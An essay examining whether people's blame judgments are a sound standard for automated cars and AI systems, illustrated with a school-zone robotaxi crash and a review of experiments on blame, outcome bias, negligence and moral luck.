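# Human blame judgments as a standard for machine conduct

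## What it means to use blame as the standard for a machine

Blame is how people respond to someone they hold at fault for something bad. It can be a belief, anger, a rebuke, or a quiet decision to have less to do with the person. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied blame between humans. It now also matters to engineers who write rules for automated cars or train language models, because they need some account of good conduct to aim at, and people's everyday judgments about fault are plentiful and easy to collect. People disagree about whether those judgments are a sound target.

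Suppose two automated cars of the same model, running the same software, drive past schools on the same morning, one on Elm Street and the other on Oak Street. Each passes a line of stopped cars that hides the pavement. Both are doing 20 mph in a 25 mph zone, and neither car's sensors detect anyone. Nobody steps out on Elm Street, but on Oak Street a child runs out from between two of the stopped cars. The automated car there brakes as hard as it can but hits her.

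The two cars did the same thing on the same information until the child appeared, yet only the Oak Street car will make the news. The crash may teach nothing to the person who writes the speed rule for both cars, since the rule has to fix a speed before anyone knows whether a child is there, and it can't control which car meets one. Or the crash may be evidence about the risk. If children run out more often than the rule-writer had assumed, 20 mph was too fast, but it was too fast on Elm Street as well, and people who are angry only at the Oak Street car overlook that.

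Two human drivers who behave identically, where only one hits someone, are mostly a thought experiment, because no two people drive exactly alike. In a fleet of cars with the same driving system, this situation is normal. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to that account, the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about forty feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries. Five days later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering an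 estimated 3,067 vehicles, only one of which had hit her (NHTSA, 2026).

Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports opposing reactions. Two leaders of the labour union Teamsters California called the investigation a "horrifying wake-up call" and wanted the state to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. A parent from a local road-safety group said that more Waymo vehicles, along with better street design and traffic calming, would help make the city's streets safer for children.

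### Four verdicts on one crash

People who argue about a crash like this are often answering different questions. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2021) distinguishes several kinds of moral judgment and treats punishment separately. Four verdicts matter for machine rules.

A permissibility judgment is about whether an action is allowed, and people typically make it before anyone acts. A wrongness judgment is about the act itself rather than the agent, and it fits best when someone intentionally broke a moral norm without a good enough reason. A blame judgment is about how much an agent is at fault for something bad. People make it after the event, and it can apply even to an accident. A judgment of deserved punishment is about what sanction, if any, the agent should receive.

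| Judgment | Question about the two cars | What people consider | Can the answer differ between the streets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | May a car pass a school and a line of stopped cars at 20 mph? | The kind of action | No |
| Wrongness | Was it wrong to drive at that speed there? | The action, and what the agent knew and intended | No |
| Blame | How far is the car, or its maker, at fault for what happened? | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, whether the agent could and should have prevented it | Yes: only Oak Street has an injury to be at fault for |
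| Deserved punishment | Should anyone pay a fine or lose a permit? | Mostly the blame, plus the purpose of the sanction | Yes |

The verdicts can also differ from one another in variations of the Oak Street case. Suppose the car had swerved across a solid line to miss the child. The traffic code forbids that, but hardly anyone would call it wrong. Suppose instead that the company's engineers knew their system reacted late to small figures and released it anyway to meet a deadline. Many people would call that decision wrong even if no child ever ran out. A car doing 20 in a 25 zone is within the limit, but a critic can still blame its maker because a careful driver would have slowed down. The same critic may want a software change but no fine.

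*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between wrongness and blame, in which wrongness depends largely on what the agent believed and intended, while blame and punishment also depend on what happened. An engineer who asks a thousand people whether the Oak Street car did something wrong, and another who asks them how much blame it deserves, could derive different rules from the same crash. Psychologists disagree about how cleanly people separate these judgments, which is another reason to word the question carefully.

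Punishment is the function of blame that applies least well to a car. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, doubt that blaming an AI system can serve retribution, because retribution requires a target that blame can harm, and current systems plausibly have no painful experiences. They also reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself. In practice, a company would bear any sanction for Oak Street.

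The word "blame" also has a looser, causal sense that should be set aside here. People who say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour mean only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) contrasts this sense with the blame that a person gives up when forgiving someone. Someone who says that the Oak Street car "is to blame" may mean only that the car did the hitting, not a van.

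Judging that someone deserves blame is also different from blaming them. A criminal's accomplice can recognise that the crime was wrong and still admire how well his partner carried it out. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that blame requires more than a verdict, and they propose anger, a changed relationship or protest as the missing part. A blame judgment, as defined above, is only the verdict, since that is what a survey or a data set can record. But researchers cannot tell from a rating of "6 out of 7" whether the respondent has a considered view of the driver's fault or is just upset about the child.

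### Which answers count as correct

Engineers use the term ground truth for the answers they treat as correct when they specify, train or test a system. In pedestrian detection, the label "child" is correct if there was a child, and a second person can check by looking at the picture. When software has to behave well, the label is somebody's opinion about conduct, and it is much less clear what a second person would be checking.

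*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that anyone who scores a model's ethics against an answer key assumes, usually without saying so, that there are moral facts and that people can discover them. Philosophers have not settled whether moral facts exist. Even if they do, the paper adds, the examples a model is trained on do not match the range of situations it will face in the world. A self-driving car trained on people's verdicts about simple written crash scenarios would have this problem on any ordinary drive.

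A developer can use human verdicts to measure what people will accept, without claiming that they establish moral facts. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts this use but objects that researchers often present sociological facts as ethical ones. This seems right, and it applies directly to blame. A study can show that most people blamed the Oak Street car, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the car was at fault, and another to conclude that cars should drive differently.

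### Before the outcome and after it

Judging a decision ex ante means judging it by what was known when the agent made it, while judging it ex post means doing so with the outcome known. The Elm Street and Oak Street cars differ only ex post, because one of them hit a child.

People seldom ask who is at fault until something has gone wrong, so they usually make blame judgments ex post. They can still ask an ex ante question. NHTSA, for example, is investigating whether the Waymo car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children about. A driver could have taken those facts into account before the girl moved. But everyone now answering the question knows that she did move. That knowledge can cause hindsight bias, which is seeing an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, which is rating the same decision as worse because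 it ended badly.

Blame also depends on which decision is being judged. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defends the braking. The car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and the company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14. If the model is right, that is a real reduction in harm. But the comparison seems to take the approach speed as given. A car can brake well and still have approached too fast, and NHTSA is asking about conduct that includes the approach.

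There is some doubt about what the car's software could have inferred from the scene. NHTSA describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, while the NTSB, drawing on video, describes it as queuing at a stop sign. One might expect children to get out of cars queuing outside a school at half past eight. The NTSB account, released in March 2026, did not determine the probable cause.

### How blame gets into machine rules

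Blame reaches the rules that machines follow by three routes:

- Engineers can write fault into a formal rule, as the company Mobileye did with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash.
- Developers can use people's verdicts as labels for training or testing a model, a practice with an early relative in the ETHICS data set of Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which tests whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments about written scenarios.
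- Rule-writers can imagine the jurors, reporters and regulators who would pick over a future crash, and choose whatever rule would be easiest to defend to them.

The imagined critic is probably the hardest influence to study, because there is no formula or data set to examine. It is also a guess about blame by someone whose employer could be blamed.

### The case for blame and the case against

Those who favour blame as a standard can point out that there are few alternatives. A speed limit sets one number, but it does not settle how much to slow down beside a line of stopped cars at drop-off time. Almost anyone who hears about Oak Street will have a view on that. If the aim is to find the norms people live by, their verdicts on particular cases are the best record available.

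Blame judgments also carry more information than their reputation suggests. On Malle's account, people who assign blame usually ask first whether the agent caused the event and then whether it was intentional. If it was, they consider the agent's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the agent could and should have prevented it. People who blame in public must also be ready to defend their judgment. If someone objects that the driver could not have seen the child, a blamer who has no reply loses credibility. Malle suggests that having to give grounds helps make blame discerning. Blame judgments also cover accidents, where a car's designers most need help and get the least from permissibility judgments.

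Blame can also change the target's future behaviour, which Altehenger and Menges count among its valuable functions. They argue that blaming AI systems would still serve enough of these functions to give people some reason to do it, though other reasons might outweigh that one. They separate the question of whether blaming machines makes sense from whether a machine can deserve blame. Their argument gives only indirect support to using blame as a design target, since a practice can help correct conduct without being a good way to define correct conduct.

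Another reason to use blame as the standard is that machines need public acceptance. They share streets with people who did not choose them, and a car that the public finds intolerable will not stay on the road, however good its safety record. The Teamsters, for example, were asking for Waymo's permit to be taken away. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts can go further and say that social acceptability is the closest measurable thing to ethical behaviour.

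The opposing view is that a blame judgment is a reaction, and that much of what shapes it is unrelated to fault. The clearest example is moral luck, the philosophical term for the apparent dependence of a person's blameworthiness on things outside that person's control. Everything that differed between Elm Street and Oak Street was outside the cars' control. Blame also depends on visibility, because people make no judgment when a car passes a school too fast and nothing happens. A rule-writer who learns from blame therefore learns from a small and unrepresentative sample of decisions.

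People also assign blame, and respond to it, to protect themselves. The Teamsters mentioned the threat to drivers' jobs and the danger to children in the same sentence of their statement, and the most favourable account of the crash came from the company that operated the car. Self-interest doesn't make either account wrong, but it does mean that neither is a neutral judgment of fault. Even Malle, who thinks well of blame, grants that people have considerable leeway in judging what someone else could have known or done.

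Under this standard, a machine may avoid blame without reducing harm. A car that stops in its lane whenever it is uncertain will seldom be at fault when a van hits it from behind, but the occupants are still hurt.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a blame judgment when a machine is trained to match it. People usually have reasons for blaming someone, and the person blamed can ask what they are, but a training label usually leaves them out. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) examines this concern in language models by comparing the moral judgments of models and humans, along with the reasons they give. Two people might both rate the Oak Street car "somewhat to blame", one because of its speed and the other because the child was hurt. A designer can change only the speed in advance, and the rating alone does not show which reason the machine is learning from.

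### Accuracy, stability and harm

Both positions bundle together three questions that need separate answers.

Blame judgments are accurate about fault if people blame one agent more than another because it actually behaved worse. If most people blame only the Oak Street car, then either fault depends partly on luck or most people are mistaken.

Blame judgments can vary between judges. The union leaders and the road-safety parent drew opposite lessons from the same crash, so a developer would build a different car depending on which group they surveyed. Even agreement would not prove the judgments accurate, because everyone might blame the Oak Street car more and be making the same error.

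*Does optimising for blame judgments reduce harm?* It may not, even if people agree on those judgments and are right. Suppose everybody correctly agrees that the Oak Street car was not at fault because the child gave it no chance to avoid her. A system built to avoid fault would then learn nothing from the crash, even if a lower speed would have spared her. Conversely, unfair blame for the crash might frighten the company into slowing every car near every school, which would make the children on Elm Street safer.

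## How people decide whom to blame and how much

Anyone who wants a machine to satisfy people's blame judgments needs to know what those judgments depend on. Psychologists disagree about this, especially about the order of an observer's thoughts. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" models, in which people work out what an agent did and meant and then blame accordingly, from "blame-early" models, in which people blame first and look for grounds afterwards.

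### The Path Model

Malle's sequence of questions comes from the Path Model of Blame, a blame-late theory that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*. In this model, the answer to each question determines what an observer asks next. The Oak Street crash illustrates each step.

Blame starts when an observer notices that something has violated a norm. Seeing an injured child in the road is enough to start it. This step demands little, because even psychopaths, who do not care about norms, can tell when someone has broken one. On Elm Street, observers have no violation to notice, so they never begin to blame anyone.

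The observer then asks whether an agent caused the injury. If a falling branch had hit the girl, people might be sad or angry but would have nobody to blame. On Oak Street the car hit her. But under the model, the norm must also apply to the agent, which means the agent must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. This is why people don't blame infants. An observer who thinks a car can't do this will look for someone else to blame, perhaps the company or the adult who let the girl out of the car.

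Once the observer has identified an agent, they ask whether it brought the event about intentionally, and the next question in the model depends on the answer. Nobody thinks the Oak Street car meant to hit the child, so the observer then asks whether the car should have prevented the crash and whether it could have.

The "should" question concerns obligation, and people usually take the answer for granted when they judge drivers. Direct evidence on obligation is sparse because most experiments use stories in which the duty is obvious. Some evidence comes from hierarchies, where people hold those in higher positions to stronger obligations and blame them more when things go wrong.

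The "could" question concerns capacity, which includes the ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. Suppose the girl appears six metres ahead of the car, the software takes a fifth of a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by seven metres per second every second. From 20 mph the car needs about seven and a half metres to stop, so it hits her at roughly 10 mph. From 15 mph it needs about four and a half metres and stops before reaching her. At 20 mph, the car could not have avoided her once she appeared, but it could have done so by slowing down a few seconds earlier, if it could have foreseen a child there. The answer about capacity therefore depends on which moment an observer considers, and the model does not specify which one they should.

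For the other branch, suppose instead that the car steers into a parked van on purpose because that is the only way to miss the girl. The damage to the van is now intentional, so the observer asks about reasons. Saving a child is a good reason, so the observer assigns little blame. The observer would assign a lot if the car had hit the van to get its passenger there half a minute sooner.

People needn't work through these questions slowly or consciously. Sometimes several answers are obvious from the event itself. For example, nobody who hears of a school shooting wonders whether it was intentional. People can also assume an answer beforehand. An observer who believes that technology companies cut corners may take it as given that this one could have prevented the crash.

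### Cushman's two processes

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet punishing them equally doesn't seem right.

To find out what drives these reactions, Cushman wrote short stories in which he independently varied what the agent believed, what the agent wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either believes or does not believe that the heat will burn her partner's hand, and she either wants it to or does not. The partner then either suffers a burn or lets go in time. Separate groups of participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved and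 how much punishment. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

| Judgment | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome mattered about seven times as much for blame as for wrongness, but even for blame, the agent's beliefs mattered more than the outcome.

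Cushman explains the pattern with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. People judge wrongness and permissibility mainly by the second process, but they use both to decide blame and punishment. The two processes can conflict when someone does harm by accident.

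A further experiment tested this by changing the stories in which nobody was hurt. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned by it. People blamed a malicious Jenny less in this version than when nobody was hurt, although she had attempted the same thing. Wrongness ratings hardly changed. Cushman's explanation is that an injury makes people look for its cause, and here they find the other piece of metal and not Jenny. Without an injury, they don't look for a cause and judge her only by her bad intention. The Path Model can perhaps accommodate this if people treat the burn as the event in one version and the attempt as the event in the other, but it would then need an explanation for why they switch. If the same holds for carelessness, people might blame a company whose car speeds past a child less if another vehicle then hits her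 than if she gets home safely.

Malle and colleagues object that Cushman's account predicts little about blame for unintended harm except that it will be low. But such blame varies a good deal, depending on what the agent should and could have done. This gap in the account is serious for accidents involving machines. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, also doubt that blame and punishment come from the same process, because in their experiments punishment depended on outcomes much more than blame did.

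### Culpable control

The main blame-early theory is psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, describe blame as an automatic judgment in which people revise the evidence to fit an initial hypothesis about who is to blame. In this process, which they call "blame validation", an observer who dislikes the agent or is shocked by the harm wants to blame someone, and so overestimates how far the agent controlled its behaviour, how far that behaviour caused the harm, and how far the agent should have foreseen it.

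In Alicke's best-known experiment, a speeding driver causes an accident. Some participants read that he was hurrying home to hide a present for his parents, others that he wanted to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine judged him to be more of a cause of the crash. Similarly, an observer of the Oak Street crash who already resents the company might overestimate how easily its car could have foreseen the child.

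### Evidence that separates the accounts

The Path Model predicts what people want to know about a bad event, and in what order. Guglielmo and Malle tested these predictions by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask anything they liked. Participants mostly asked what or who had caused it. If they already knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and if they knew it was, they asked about the person's reasons. When the event was unintentional, they asked many questions about prevention, but also some about background details and other people's involvement. When the experimenters instead offered particular kinds of information, participants were quickest to accept the kind the model predicts, even with only two seconds to decide.

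These results come from the laboratory that proposed the model, and they do not show when blame begins. Someone who has already picked a culprit might ask the same questions to build a case. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that people may go back and forth between blame, causes and ideas of how things might have gone differently, so that these influence each other.

How people revise their blame is a better test, because the two sides predict different results. Someone who wants to blame should readily accept facts that make the agent look worse and resist facts that make the agent look better. Monroe and Malle asked people to rate blame, gave them a new fact about intention, reasons or preventability, and let them change their rating. In four studies, which Malle and colleagues summarise, people lowered their ratings for mitigating facts about as readily as they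 raised them for aggravating ones. Their final ratings averaged the same as those of a control group given all the facts at once. In related experiments, people took longer to revise when a new fact moved them from one branch of the model to the other. Most people told that "Eric broke Monica's arm" assume an accident. If they then learn his reason, they have to reconsider his intention, which takes longer than taking in a fact about whether he could have prevented it.

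That is good evidence against a general wish to blame. But in a later study by Monroe and Malle, which Kupfer and colleagues describe, strong political partisans in the United States gave less weight to mitigating facts when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side.

The evidence on character is harder to interpret. Malle and colleagues reply to the cocaine study that a man hiding drugs may well drive faster and pay less attention, so participants could have been drawing a sensible inference, though the experiment did not measure whether they were. They also cite a study by Nadler and McDonnell in which oxygen tanks explode in a man's garden shed and kill a teenager. People blamed the man more if he was illegally giving oxygen to football players, and less if he was caring for a sick daughter, than if he kept the tanks for his business. A wish to blame would explain only the increase. But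 the daughter's illness did not make the tanks any safer, so participants were not judging the risk alone. American criminal law also sometimes considers why someone took a risk. In another study by Nadler, character affected blame when each participant read about one agent, but not when each participant compared two. A developer who collects blame ratings could therefore get different labels by showing cases in pairs instead of one at a time.

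Cushman's table also fits poorly with culpable control. Kupfer and colleagues point out that if a shocking outcome leads people to exaggerate an agent's bad intentions, it should raise judgments of wrongness as well as blame. In Cushman's data, it barely raised judgments of wrongness. Kupfer and colleagues also report that distracted people can still tell an accident from a deliberate act but judge the accident more harshly than usual. This fits the idea that excusing an accident takes effort because it means overriding a reaction to the harm.

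*Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) raises a different difficulty, since victim blaming may be an exception to standard models. Defenders of the Path Model can reply that people who blame a victim have convinced themselves that the victim could have prevented the crime. That may be what these people think, but it also shows that someone can follow every step of the model and reach an indefensible verdict.

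The Path Model seems to best describe how people judge when they have the facts and no stake in the answer. The culpable control model probably describes their judgments better when they dislike the agent. A company whose car has just hit a child cannot count on observers being neutral.

### What blame is for

The questions in the Path Model make sense if the purpose of blame is to regulate conduct. People blame intentional violations heavily and preventable accidents to some extent, but they largely excuse what nobody could have prevented. Malle and colleagues point out that this directs blame at the behaviour agents control most, which criticism is most likely to change. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* notes that criticism can also have downsides for the critic, the person criticised and the wider community, among others, and uses this to explain why communities expect people to have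 evidence before they blame.

Blame also shows others what the blamer cares about. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) treats blame that one person communicates to another as the basic kind, and argues that its point is to bring the two into closer alignment. A neighbour who complains to the company about the Oak Street car is telling it that 20 mph past a school is too fast, whatever the posted limit.

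The norms that people enforce through blame may be bad. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that people often use blame to enforce social expectations, especially expectations of people with less power, and they worry that robots will reinforce this. They cite journalists who called Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant with a female voice, "hysterical" when it malfunctioned. A developer who treated such reactions as evidence of fault would train the machine to conform to a stereotype.

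A robot may also need to judge blame itself, to decide whom to rely on. Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?*, imagines a delivery robot that gives a parcel to a human colleague, Bob, and later learns that it never arrived. Bob may have stolen it, forgotten it, lacked access to the building or misread the name, or someone may have taken it after he delivered it. If he forgot, the robot should hesitate to give him anything urgent, but if he lacked access, he is still a good choice for every other building. The robot could not choose between these responses using only a single number for how much Bob is to blame.

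### Teaching by punishing accidents

Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman argue that punishing a pure accident can make sense, even though the person who caused it had no bad intention to correct. If people punish to change what others do in future, punishing unintended harm is useful because people can learn to take more care. In a talk reported by The Hindu, Cushman compared an accident to a teacher's "teachable moment". When a child breaks a tea cup, the parent has a chance to show what matters to them.

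Punishing people for accidents might work for practical reasons. A parent usually can't see how carefully a child was holding a cup, but can see that it is broken. A parent who excused every accident would also hear that excuse often. Punishment may even reduce forgetting, although nobody chooses to forget. A driver who has been criticised for not checking a mirror is more likely to think of it next time. These reasons explain why punishing accidents could be useful, but they don't show that the child or the driver deserved it, and the practice can still be unfair to the person punished.

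The argument applies poorly to the Oak Street car itself. Public anger does not change its software, which will pass the next school at 20 mph unless an engineer intervenes. The engineers also have much better ways to learn than a parent does. They can replay the crash at 15 mph, or with the child a metre further away, and search the fleet's records for every other time a car took the same risk. That search would turn up Elm Street, where nobody blamed anyone. To correct the software, the engineers need to know in some detail what went wrong, and they can't learn that from how angry the public is.

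This reasoning applies much better to the company. Regulators and neighbours cannot inspect the software as the engineers can. Much like the parent, they see the injury but have to guess how much care was taken. Making the company pay for injuries gives it a reason to look for dangers that outsiders don't know about. Strict liability, the legal rule that a party must pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't at fault, can work this way.

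Machine learning is an intermediate case. Developers cannot rewrite a trained neural network line by line, and they often shape its behaviour with rewards and penalties. If a simulated car incurs a penalty equal to the harm it does on each drive, its average penalty over millions of drives reflects how risky its driving is, even though any single penalty depends on luck. But this works only if uneventful drives are counted too and the penalty is proportionate to the harm. Blame meets neither condition, because people rarely judge drives on which nothing happens, and the blame they assign also depends on the wrongdoer's intention, character and identity.

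### Intention, obligation and capacity in a machine

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, applied a simplified Path Model to a road accident. They told 2,647 people about a crash caused by either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, along with five facts: whether the agent intended the crash, wanted it, could foresee it, was a capable driver, and tried to prevent it. On a scale from 0 to 100, intention raised blame by about 9 points and desire by 5 to 6. Blame was lower when the crash was unforeseeable or the agent had tried to prevent it. The pattern was similar for the car and the human. But the researchers combined the facts in every possible way, so some participants read about a car that intended to crash and also tried to prevent the crash, and it is unclear how they interpreted this.

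People can evidently apply the word "intended" to a car, but it is less clear what the word refers to. A driving system may have goals that its engineers wrote and a planned route that they can read in its logs, and either could serve as an intention. A network that learned to drive from examples may have no such record, and developers cannot yet reliably work out a network's goals from its internal workings. An observer who needs to know whether a swerve was deliberate may have to rely on the company's description of it.

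A human driver has obligations, knows about them and can answer for them. A self-driving car can follow a rule about schools without understanding that it owes anything to the children. The duty to prevent a crash seems to fall on the people who build and operate the car. Consistent with this, participants in the study by Stojilović and colleagues gave the car's programmer an average blame rating of 71 out of 100, the taxi company 68 and the manufacturer 66, most of which would be missed by rating only the car.

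The oddest result was that participants blamed incapable drivers, human or machine, between 4 and 5 points more than capable ones, whereas the Path Model predicts less blame for an agent with less capacity to prevent the harm. The researchers suspect that their wording caused this, because it described how well the agent drove in general and not whether it could have prevented this crash. Participants may also have thought, reasonably, that a bad driver should not be on the road. That reasoning is stronger for machines. Nobody chose how quickly a human driver can react, but engineers chose the Oak Street car's sensors, brakes and approach speed, and a company decided that the car was good enough to drive past a school.

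## Why the same decision is blamed more when it ends badly

People in Cushman's experiment blamed Jenny more when her partner suffered a burn, but they were not necessarily mistaken. They did not know what precautions she had taken, so they could reasonably suspect from the burn that she was careless. To test whether an outcome distorts judgment, an experimenter has to tell people everything the decision-maker knew, so that the outcome gives them no further evidence about the decision.

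### Judging a decision with all the facts

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged the same decisions with different outcomes. One case concerns a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version and kills the man in the other. Baron and Hershey reminded participants to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, and had them rate it from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

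The 20 students in the first experiment gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Each student saw both versions, spread out among 15 cases, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Across all such pairs, students gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, rated the success higher 44% of the time, and the failure higher 9%.

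Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the story said, but a gamble with stated odds leaves less room for that suspicion. In the third experiment, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the thinking behind the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the thinking behind taking the safe $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

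In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students saw only one outcome. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions, the other student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because the unknown deck then looks better than even. The student who lost had therefore chosen better than the student who won. Yet among participants who changed their minds about letting this student decide for them again, 13 of 14 became more willing after wins, and 12 of 15 became less willing after losses.

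Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a useful habit of judging decisions by their outcomes. In ordinary life, nobody knows everything the decision-maker knew, so a disaster is some evidence of a bad decision. Governments, for example, set up inquiries into failed policies but seldom into successful ones. A patient's death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating, though the experiments supported this explanation for only some of the cases. A few participants seemed to treat luck as a talent, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

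Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, not blame for it. Baron and Hershey deliberately avoided asking about responsibility because they accept that there can be good reasons to punish people more for worse results. Their experiments show that results affect people's judgments of thinking, even though outcomes are irrelevant to how good the thinking was. Philosophers disagree about whether outcomes are also irrelevant to blame.

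### Replications

The original samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, then repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers commonly call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77.

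The replication casts doubt on the claim that people recognise outcomes as irrelevant and are swayed by them anyway. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned after their first experiment said that the outcome should not count, and those seven still showed the bias. But only 44 of the replication's online participants said this. Those 44 also showed the bias (d = 0.64), but the average participant rated taking the outcome into account at more than 4 out of 5. Some participants may have been thinking of the outcomes that the physician should have considered before deciding. Or people may see the objection to using outcomes only after they have seen the same decision with two endings, as the students had.

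Neither experiment included a version with no outcome, so it is unclear whether a death makes people harsher or a recovery makes them more generous.

A related finding has not held up as well. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes affected how ethical a decision seemed to people, especially when the victim was an identified person. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce this result in its main preregistered analysis. This failure does not undermine the heart case, which involved ratings of thinking rather than ethics, but it is a reason not to assume that outcomes affect every kind of moral judgment in the same way.

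### Anna and Beth

Kneer and Machery tested four kinds of moral judgment, including blame. In their story, Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but when she returns, her son is still standing where she left him.

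In the first study, 196 people each read about one mother and rated her on seven-point scales. In the second, 95 people read about both and rated them one after the other. The table gives the effect of the outcome in each study and the share of people in the second study who gave the two mothers identical ratings.

| Judgment | Effect when people saw one mother (d) | Effect when people saw both (d) | Gave both mothers the same rating |
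|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who saw only Anna's case blamed her more than people who saw only Beth's case blamed Beth. Of those who saw both, 87% blamed them equally, and a minority accounted for the remaining difference in average blame. More than a third of participants, however, still gave the two mothers different punishment ratings.

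The pattern held in a second story, about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and doesn't test it. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is safe. Among 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally, but only 55% gave them equal punishment. Kneer and Machery also asked 121 other people a general question, with no story, about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind and differ only in luck. About three quarters agreed that the two are equally blameworthy, and just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

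The 87% calls for caution because the unlucky mother always came first, and anyone who rates two nearly identical stories in a row can see what a consistent answer looks like. Some participants may have wanted to look fair. When Baron and Hershey put other cases between the two versions, fewer than half of the pairs received equal ratings, although that experiment asked a different question. The answers to the abstract question are harder to attribute to a wish to look consistent, because participants had no earlier rating to match.

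The wording of the question may also affect how much outcomes change blame. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which is a question about the act. Cushman, who found that outcomes affected judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness, had asked how much blame the agent deserved. Someone can consistently say that a reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for the driving but not to blame for any harm, since there was none. A developer who asks how blameworthy it was to drive past the school at 20 mph could therefore get different answers from one who asks how much the car is to blame.

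### Negligence

When people see only one case, the outcome seems to affect blame largely through judgments of negligence, which means failing to notice or guard against a risk one should have known about. Participants thought Anna and Beth knew equally little about the danger, but they agreed more strongly that Anna should have known, apparently because the drowning made an accident seem more likely in hindsight.

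Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested this explanation by varying how careless the agent was. They used a story from Alicke's research in which Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs while his family is away, and kills the person he finds there with either a baseball bat or a gun. The dead man is either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, who was collecting some of her things. The 300 participants blamed Garmess about one point more on a 0-to-10 scale for killing the boyfriend. They also considered him more negligent in that version, by enough to account for the difference in blame.

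A second experiment, with 241 people, added a version in which Garmess has no weapon and just calls out, and the startled visitor falls on the stairs. The visitor dies if he is the boyfriend but runs off unhurt if he is the burglar. Participants blamed Garmess very little in either case, with no significant difference between the two. When he attacked with a bat or a gun, they blamed him more for killing the boyfriend than for scaring off the burglar.

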